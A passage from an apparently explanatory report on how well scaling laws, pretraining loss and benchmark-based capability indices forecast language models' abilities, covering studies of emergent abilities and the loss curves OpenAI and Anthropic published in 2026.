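*C* is the training compute, and α and *k* are constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models. OpenAI recorded the predictions before training ended and used only information from before the run. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report's chart shows only the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

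OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation is far longer than the 1.6-fold one in the PassUntil experiment on the same benchmark. But OpenAI used only problems that every small model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts, so the forecast concerned a skill that was already present and improving. OpenAI made no prediction for the 15 problems it left out, which come closest to the case that worries supporters of a cap.

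The same report describes an ability that OpenAI considered hard to predict. In a task called "hindsight neglect", a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision. For example, taking a bet with a 90% chance of losing $500 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad decision, even if the person happens to win. Larger models had tended to do worse on such questions because they judged the bet by its result, yet GPT-4 got nearly all of them right, when extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

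In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta forecast its largest Llama 3 model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. It first trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and related their compute to the log-probability they gave to the right answers. It then fitted an S-curve to predict accuracy from that log-probability. The forecast for the final model, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, was only slightly too low.

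Meta describes this as extrapolating over four orders of magnitude, though the final run used about 3,800 times the compute of the largest of the small runs. The S-curve, the riskier of the two steps, needed much less extrapolation because Meta also fitted it to the older Llama 2 models. The largest of these had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1/45 of the new model's compute. A developer forecasting a skill that its previous models lack would have no such points to fit.

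### How often the trends are regular

OpenAI and Meta chose which forecasts to publish, so their results may not show how common regular trends are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho tested this with results for 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024. They checked whether accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Accuracy followed the line closely for 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or jumped.

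The 39% is a share of the tasks in one study and doesn't measure how often forecasts succeed. Lourie, Hu and Cho judged how well a line fitted existing results. They also counted tasks with sharply S-shaped curves as irregular, since such curves are hard to extrapolate from their flat part. Some of these tasks might be predictable for a developer whose models have already reached the steep part, as Meta's had on ARC Challenge.

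Their examples of how easily a trend can change are more worrying for forecasters. One comparison used models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection that includes code. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4 text, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a description. When they measured loss on code instead, the C4 models appeared to do much better on HellaSwag at the same loss. This makes sense because a model that has seen little code can have a high loss on code and still be good at everyday sentences. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection seemed better.

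Small differences in the test mattered too. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell as scale increased in Gadre's study but followed a clean trend in another study, which used more answer options and differed in other details. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one. A developer therefore can't assume that a published trend will hold for its own models and has to establish it again with its own data and test format.

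Performance on tests in which the model writes its own answer can also be predicted only over a limited range of compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller and less-trained models to predict the pass rate of Pythia-12B, a public model that took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP to train. The forecasts were useful if the largest model in the fit had at least roughly a hundredth of that compute. Below that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance across a thousandfold gap in compute, so a hundredfold isn't a general limit, but OpenAI also had more control over how it trained its small models and which problems it included.

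### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In 2024 the three researchers behind the mirage paper, with six others, examined why forecasts of multiple-choice scores so often fail. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a score from beginning to end:

1. The model gives a log-probability to the right answer, out of everything it could write next.
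2. The tester converts this into an ordinary probability.
3. The tester ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
4. The model gets a point if the right option has the highest probability.

For each question, they calculated how strongly the score at each stage correlated with training compute across a family of models. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage did not change the models' ranking. The share fell to about 40% at the third stage and further at the fourth. The same pattern appeared in most of the five model families and twelve benchmarks.

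Multiple-choice scores become hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It gets the point if each of the others has 20%, but not if one of them has 60%. A scaling law for the probability of the right answer can't distinguish these cases. Larger models also tend to give more probability to the wrong options, presumably because they learn what kind of phrase could follow the question. For a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

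Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. If a model moves probability from one wrong option to another, the effect on its score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right answer, so these effects may not cancel out across questions. The Brier score doesn't help much either, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A curve can look smoother under a continuous metric and still be hard to predict from compute.

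Meta's ARC Challenge forecast worked despite this. An S-curve fitted to measured accuracies already reflects how models typically treat the wrong options, so it can work as long as the larger model treats them similarly. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured correlations for individual questions, while developers usually want to predict the total score. Their explanation covers only multiple-choice tests. A model that writes a program or breaks into a network isn't choosing from a list of answers, so the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores is weak evidence that hacking ability will be unpredictable.

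### Finding a signal before the score rises

If all existing models score at the level of guessing, a forecaster needs some other sign of progress. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got one by giving small models extra training on the task itself. This fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise show it, and the more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They used this to predict when models would gain the ability without fine-tuning:

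1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tune each on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples *D*, find the pretraining loss *E* at which accuracy starts to rise.
3. Fit the formula *E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *c*.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

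They used a public model with 3 billion parameters for the fit and checked it on larger ones with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU, they could predict when the ability would appear from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 2.3 on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

These predictions counted as correct if they were within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. Snell's group also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear once loss fell by another 0.15, and calculated that Meta would have to go from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters to get there, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. An error of 0.1 can therefore mean a much larger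 model, though many of their errors were well below 0.1. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because Meta never released a larger Llama 2 and it trained Llama 3 on different data.

A warning at a quarter of the required compute would help a developer that scales up in small steps, but it would have covered only a small part of the 45-fold increase between Meta's two generations. Snell and colleagues say their results fall far short of OpenAI's thousandfold forecast, which concerned a skill that had already appeared. They add that high-stakes uses may need a forecast that far ahead. They also doubt that fine-tuning on one task would work as well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

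Another possible sign is how performance changes on questions of different difficulty. Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and found that a flat average can hide opposite trends. They scored 56 models by the probability each gave to the right option. On MMLU, performance on the hardest questions fell with scale before it rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell, and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out below a certain amount of compute, and the overall score rose sharply once both were rising.

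One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the right option a probability of 18% and gave 29% to an option that would have been right if the question had said "does". Wu and Lo attribute this to the models overlooking the negation. More generally, a model may first get better at an easier task that leads to the wrong answer, then learn the intended task. This may have happened with hindsight neglect, where judging a bet by its result is easier than calculating whether it was worth taking.

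Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, fits separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the take-off point. It extends both curves, averages them, and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU, an arithmetic test and a test of Persian, it predicted the rise better than an ordinary S-curve did. But Wu and Lo set the take-off point by hand after seeing the larger models' scores, which a real forecaster couldn't do. For MMLU, they set it at about 3 × 10²² FLOP and forecast the scores of the public models above that. They also chose the curves' shapes to match patterns they had already observed.

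Sorting the questions by small models' scores may exaggerate the pattern, too, because some questions will look easy only by luck. The paper's example from the easiest group is a question about what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models assigned a 44% probability to the correct answer, which was 90%. It's hard to believe this is one of the easiest questions in the test, and a model that just tends to pick large numbers would also get it right.

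A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the important steps of a worked solution when it sees the steps before them, so these predictions can show progress that final answers don't. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted each next token in expert solutions. They combined several such measurements to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. The rank correlation with actual performance was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. In a separate experiment within training runs, they forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

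This approach could be useful for dangerous skills, because experts can write out a solution without letting a model attempt the task. The evidence for it is stronger for ranking models than for predicting when one will succeed, and even the top-ranked model could fail every time.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by the three researchers who wrote "Scaling Laws Are Unreliable" and two others, replaces the formula with a small neural network. The network was trained on 144 public runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, it takes the model's accuracy on a task during the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of ordinary text. It then predicts accuracy over the remaining 80%, extrapolating up to fivefold in compute.

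Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which fit an S-curve from loss to accuracy. The researchers even gave the logistic laws the true future losses. The predictor also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on one with a partly different architecture. But an error of two points is less impressive than it sounds, because the scores of such small models don't vary much. The results for four tests include a baseline that always predicts the average accuracy from earlier runs:

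| Test | Error from always predicting the average | Logistic scaling law | Neural predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 points | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 points | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.9 points | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 points | 6.5 | 5.3 |

On MMLU the logistic law was hardly better than the baseline, and on BoolQ neither method did well. About 90% of the overall improvement came from using a neural network to track the task's earlier scores, and only 10% from the token probabilities. The predictor therefore relies mostly on progress that is already visible. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, in which a model picks from given answers. The predictor also requires a run to be a fifth complete, so it could help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one.

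### When equal loss means equal ability

Forecasting would be simpler if a model's loss determined its abilities, however the developer had reached that loss. This turns out to be roughly true as long as the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to see what changes the relation between general loss and loss on a task. For each copy they measured the loss on ordinary text and on the right answers to nine standard tests. The two were related by

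task loss ≈ *K* × (general loss − *E*₁)^κ + *E*₂

*E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest losses that models can reach on each kind of text with the given training data, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. Models stayed on the same curve when the researchers changed their size, input length or training algorithm settings. Dividing text into tokens differently, or using Mamba, an architecture quite unlike the transformer, shifted them only slightly. Changing the pretraining data moved them to a clearly different curve, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection had a small effect.

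Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the right answers, not accuracy. The curve held for tests on which a model never did better than guessing, which would make it useful for spotting abilities early. But Schaeffer's group had already found that for multiple-choice tests, most of the predictability disappears in going from loss to accuracy.

Studies from 2026 fill part of this gap. Lourie and colleagues checked the relation, which they call the "perplexity-capability correspondence", on a few easy tests and found that accuracy followed the same trend for two transformer designs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text, at several model sizes, and found a single curve between loss and average accuracy on five tests. For harder tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval, where small models got almost nothing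 right, it found a single curve between loss and the probability of the right answer.

Loss doesn't always predict task performance, even among models trained on the same data. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, the setting that shrinks parameters during training. Models with lower loss usually performed better on tasks, but some with similar losses performed differently, and in three of the five groups, some models did worse than others with higher loss.

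The correspondence also helps little in predicting what the next frontier model will be able to do. A developer can use it to infer that a new model will be about as capable as an old one with the same loss and data. But a developer trains a frontier model to a lower loss than any of its earlier models, so there is no old model to compare it with. Lourie and colleagues accept this, writing that models of equal perplexity have the same capabilities even when those are hard to know in advance. A forecaster still has to extend the curve to lower losses, where it may have a tipping point like the one Du's group found.

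Researchers can keep the training data fixed in an experiment, but that isn't realistic between generations of a commercial model. Meta attributes Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to more training. It chose a mixture with about 25% mathematical and reasoning text and 17% code, and built tools to find such text on the web. Changes like these are among the main ways developers improve their models, so a forecaster can't treat them as rare complications.

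Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, tested the effect of the data mixture directly by training two series of models on the same sources in different proportions. With equal compute, the series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Public models with the same loss also scored differently on MMLU and BBH.

Measuring every model on the same text doesn't solve this problem. Mayilvahanan's group did that, and the curves still shifted when the training data changed. The same caution applies to OpenAI's published chart, because two models can have equal loss on the company's code while one has learned far more biology.

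Ge's group tried to correct for the data by giving tokens different weights. For example, a token that requires reasoning might count for more in predicting a reasoning score than a common word does. The group fitted the weights to the test scores of more than 50 public models, and its predictions were typically off by about three percentage points. But this method requires models that already have the ability in different degrees, and a developer doesn't have such models for a new ability.

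Post-training weakens the link further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can greatly change task performance without any change in pretraining compute. This probably contributed to the poor correlation of 0.36 in Patel's experiment, where the 18 models had gone through six kinds of post-training.

### Forecasts need a task

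Every method described here predicts performance on a task someone has already written. OpenAI needed programming problems with automatic checks, Snell's group needed hundreds of examples for fine-tuning, and Patel's method requires worked solutions. The neural predictor did about as well on 13 tests that the researchers had left out of its training, but people had written those tests too. It also needed the model's scores on them from the start of the run.

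Forecasting dangers that people have already listed is mostly a matter of effort. A developer that worries about hacking can write hacking tasks, test its smaller models on them and publish a forecast before the next training run. If the smaller models succeed occasionally, the GPT-4 result suggests that extrapolating to a much larger model may work. If they never succeed, the best tested method of predicting when success will begin gives warning at about a quarter of the compute required, and nobody has checked it on a dangerous skill.

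None of this covers dangers nobody has thought of, and more benchmarks help only if one of them happens to require the unforeseen skill. Schaeffer's group mentions Gadre's finding that the average over dozens of benchmarks follows a clearer trend than any single one. A forecaster can use this average to predict roughly how capable the next model will be overall. But the average is smooth partly because gains on some tasks offset stagnation on others, so a developer could predict it almost exactly and still be surprised by a single skill.

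## Loss curves and capability indices of frontier models

Until late 2026, outsiders could test forecasts based on loss mainly on small or public models, because the leading companies rarely published their own models' losses. OpenAI released its figures on November 22 and Anthropic on December 4. Comparing these losses with capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number, shows how much a developer learns about a frontier model's abilities from its loss.

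### What the two companies measured

Pachocki's chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is OpenAI's best public model, and an unreleased model from November 2026. The losses are for base models, which have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has objections to basing a limit on it.

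In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) lists many of the values on both charts. Anthropic's series starts with Claude 1 in March 2023, at a loss of 0.313. The loss falls to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, and to 0.225 with an internal model from November 2026, the strongest Anthropic uses.

Each company measured loss on its own code, as the Japanese news site oaoage notes in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), so these numbers don't show that Claude 1 is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out more than three years later and has a loss of 0.761. Claude 1 gave the correct token a probability of about 73%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%, but some code is much easier to predict than other code. The loss also depends on how a developer divides the code into tokens. Suppose the negative log-probabilities for one line of code add up to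 9. If the line has 10 tokens, the loss is 0.90, and if it has 12 tokens, the loss is 0.75, although the model has predicted the line equally well.

According to oaoage, the slopes of the two curves can still be compared, but even this is risky because a 0.01 drop in loss may be harder to achieve on one text than on the other. It is safer to compare timing, such as whether both companies' losses began to fall faster in the same months.

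Both charts plot loss against time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help show whether a lower loss came from a bigger run or better methods. Without compute figures, nobody outside the companies can fit a scaling law to these models or check how well one would have predicted their losses.

According to 机器之心, Pachocki wants limits based on loss partly because he thinks loss can give early warning of emergent abilities that no test has detected yet. A record low loss can prompt a developer to look for new abilities, but it does not identify them.

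### How a capability index is built

A capability index has to combine benchmarks of very different difficulty, and most models have been tested on only some of them. The best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty from the same set of results.

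Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function from the previous section. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope *a* determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A program estimates the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores.

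Suppose all slopes are 1 and an old model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a harder one. The old model is then 2 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the second's, so the second is 3 units harder. If a new model scores 88% on the harder benchmark, it is 3 units more capable than the old model, even if it was never tested on the easy benchmark. Chains of overlapping results like this connect GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026.

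The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI, the research organization that produces the index, set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. The data are thin for such a long scale. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models were tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, also includes the company's internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, explains that the same mathematics can place a model on the scale using results from any subset of the tests. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable than comparisons between Claude and OpenAI's models.

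The same gain in the index can change scores by very different amounts. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.2 per index point, a 6-point gain raises a score of 50% to 77%, but a score of 1% only to about 3%. To predict a model's score on a particular task, a developer therefore needs to know how hard the task is, even if it can predict the index exactly.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

OpenAI's models provide a clear test of whether loss determines ability. The AECI scores in the table come from Anthropic, and the losses from OpenAI's chart:

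| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. The frontier of the public ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The differences between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 don't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks, because Epoch AI's public index gives o1 and o3 scores similar to Anthropic's, at 142.7 and 147.1.

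Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their AECI scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5, respectively.

Reinforcement learning explains much of this. The companies measured loss before this stage of training, so nothing a model learns from it can affect the figure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which trained o3 to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Loss doesn't measure the benefit of this written reasoning. If a text contains "17 × 24 =", the loss depends on the probability that the model gives to "408" without any intermediate steps. In *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news reports that OpenAI acknowledges that written reasoning doesn't lower the loss.

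Lower loss still helps when post-training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. The relation is closer among Anthropic's models from June to November 2026:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
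| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Sorting these seven models by loss almost sorts them by capability, with only Opus 5.5 and the August internal model swapped. But the capability index does not rise in proportion to the fall in loss. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, which were post-trained in the same batch, the loss fell three times as much, but the index rose by only 2 points.

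Loss therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to overall capability while a developer keeps its post-training roughly the same, but a poor one when post-training changes. A forecaster in 2024 who knew o1's exact loss and used GPT-4o for comparison would have predicted a capability index of about 127, which is 15.5 points too low. That error is in general capability, which is supposed to be easier to forecast than any single skill. The problem also goes beyond Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, because for a model such as o3, a single loss doesn't correspond to a single set of capabilities.

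### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster while the capability indices continued on their earlier trend. In an analysis published by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the chart and estimated from the data where the lines met. They left out the unreleased November model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

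The exact ratio is uncertain because the fit uses only about a dozen models, most of them from before the break. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the method, but the change is large even at the low end. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.115 below GPT-4.5's, a difference that would have taken about five years at the old rate.

If capability had sped up sevenfold as well, an index rising by 14 points a year would have begun rising by almost 100 a year, gaining more than 70 points between February and November. GPT-6.2 Astra is only 27 points above o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. METR found no break around February in either the ECI or its own capability index, the MCI.

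Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. It fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year, from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, at 0.250, to the November internal model. Part of the speedup may come from switching from public to internal models, because a company has a model internally before releasing it. Among the models Anthropic had announced, the loss fell by only 0.013 over the same period, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2.

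One possible explanation for OpenAI's break is that the company applied a backlog of pretraining research in a short period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's losses were nearly flat from GPT-4 until GPT-5.3, when they began to improve again. Until then, much of the industry's attention was on reinforcement learning. The explanation also fits the fact that OpenAI's curve was flat before 2026 while Anthropic's was still falling. If this is right, OpenAI's losses should stop falling so rapidly once the backlog is used up. But nothing OpenAI has published establishes that such a backlog existed, and the explanation doesn't account for the steady indices.

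The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits that the set of held-out text is small. The chart may also not correct for a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is equivalent to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The chart would then understate the improvement in 2024, and correcting for the tokenizer would make the early slope steeper and reduce the ratio from seven to around four.

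But a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain why the loss started to fall quickly in 2026. A small test set isn't an obvious explanation either, because OpenAI used the same text for every model. To explain the fall, the text would have to favour the newest models in particular, perhaps because their training data contained more code like it.

METR published a third explanation on December 5, in a research note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) summarizes it in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*. METR suggests that models differ both in the quality of the base model and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses long answers well can improve a lot on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes. The ECI and the MCI both let models write at length, so they measure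 the two kinds of progress together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that better use of output tokens added 12 points to the index in 2025 and better pretraining added 2, and that these contributions were reversed in 2026. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, while the loss would stay nearly flat in 2025 and fall steeply in 2026. This would explain why OpenAI's loss shows a break and the indices do not, which neither of the other explanations does alone.

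The note presents this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that its models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which is some evidence for the hypothesis. A direct test would measure all the models with the same tight limit on output. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should start rising faster in early 2026.

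It would also mean that the index rose in a straight line partly by coincidence, because progress in one area happened to speed up as progress in the other slowed down. A forecaster could not count on that happening again.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. How soon OpenAI reaches that range depends heavily on which explanation is correct. Its unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. At the new rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks and 0.68 in four months. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and almost two and a half years to reach 0.68. Pachocki also thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, which would make the loss fall even faster.

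### Earlier breaks in the capability trend

The indices' growth rate didn't change in February 2026, but it had changed before. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

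Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the results up to some date, predicted later results, then added the next result and repeated. It judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. This is a better test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can follow past results closely and still forecast badly.

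Three of the measures had accelerated. Across these three, a pair of straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models such as o3 and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate of growth. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

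The two-line result offers forecasters limited encouragement, because they could have drawn the second line only after several reasoning models existed. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models, and by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A forecast that had kept to the slower rate would have been 16 points too low after two years.

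It is also uncertain whether reasoning models caused the acceleration. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. Epoch AI says only that the timing roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so the causes are hard to separate.

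The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. The three measures that show it consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no tools, and developers have not concentrated on such tasks. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might not reveal an acceleration even if there was one.

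Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was less capable than Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error.

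A single outlier is weak evidence of the new rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that the rate rose by a factor of 1.86 if the trend changed at Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6. The company was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research rather than AI assistance, but it withheld the details.

Data from more models has since confirmed that Anthropic's progress sped up, but the cause is still unclear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a graph of AECI scores, with a recent trend of about 29 points a year. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier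 one also fits the data well. If the earlier slope was 13.6 points a year, the new slope is about 22. The two readings' forecasts for the following year therefore differ by about 7 points.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because both adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times. If so, each company has had a one-time increase rather than a new kind of acceleration, and there is no reason to expect the trend to keep getting steeper, as there would be if AI systems were speeding up the research.

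Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's base models were improving too, with loss falling from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview. But the comparison between companies weakens the case for a general acceleration in 2026. It also suggests that forecasters should track each developer separately, since a break in the leading company's trend can look like a change in the whole field.

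### Whether a point on the scale has a fixed size

All these comparisons of speed assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as a rise from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same improvement as a rise from 170 to 180.

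The ECI uses a logistic function to set the size of its steps, so an improvement from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts the same as one from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped functions can fit the same scores about as well but would space the models differently, making Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead over the trend larger or smaller. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem in practice, since replacing the ECI scores with ranks gives similar results.

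Lewis is more concerned about the benchmarks, which researchers design to distinguish between the models available at the time. Many new ones appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, just as reasoning models arrived. These newer benchmarks distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. The index may therefore have tilted towards what the new models were good at, which would make progress look faster. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. WeirdML's steady trend is consistent with such a tilt, but also with Epoch AI's explanation that developers didn't train their models for tasks like WeirdML's.

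Time horizons have the same problem, even though they are measured in hours and minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI put together. Counting doublings avoids this absurd result, but doublings may not be equal advances either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

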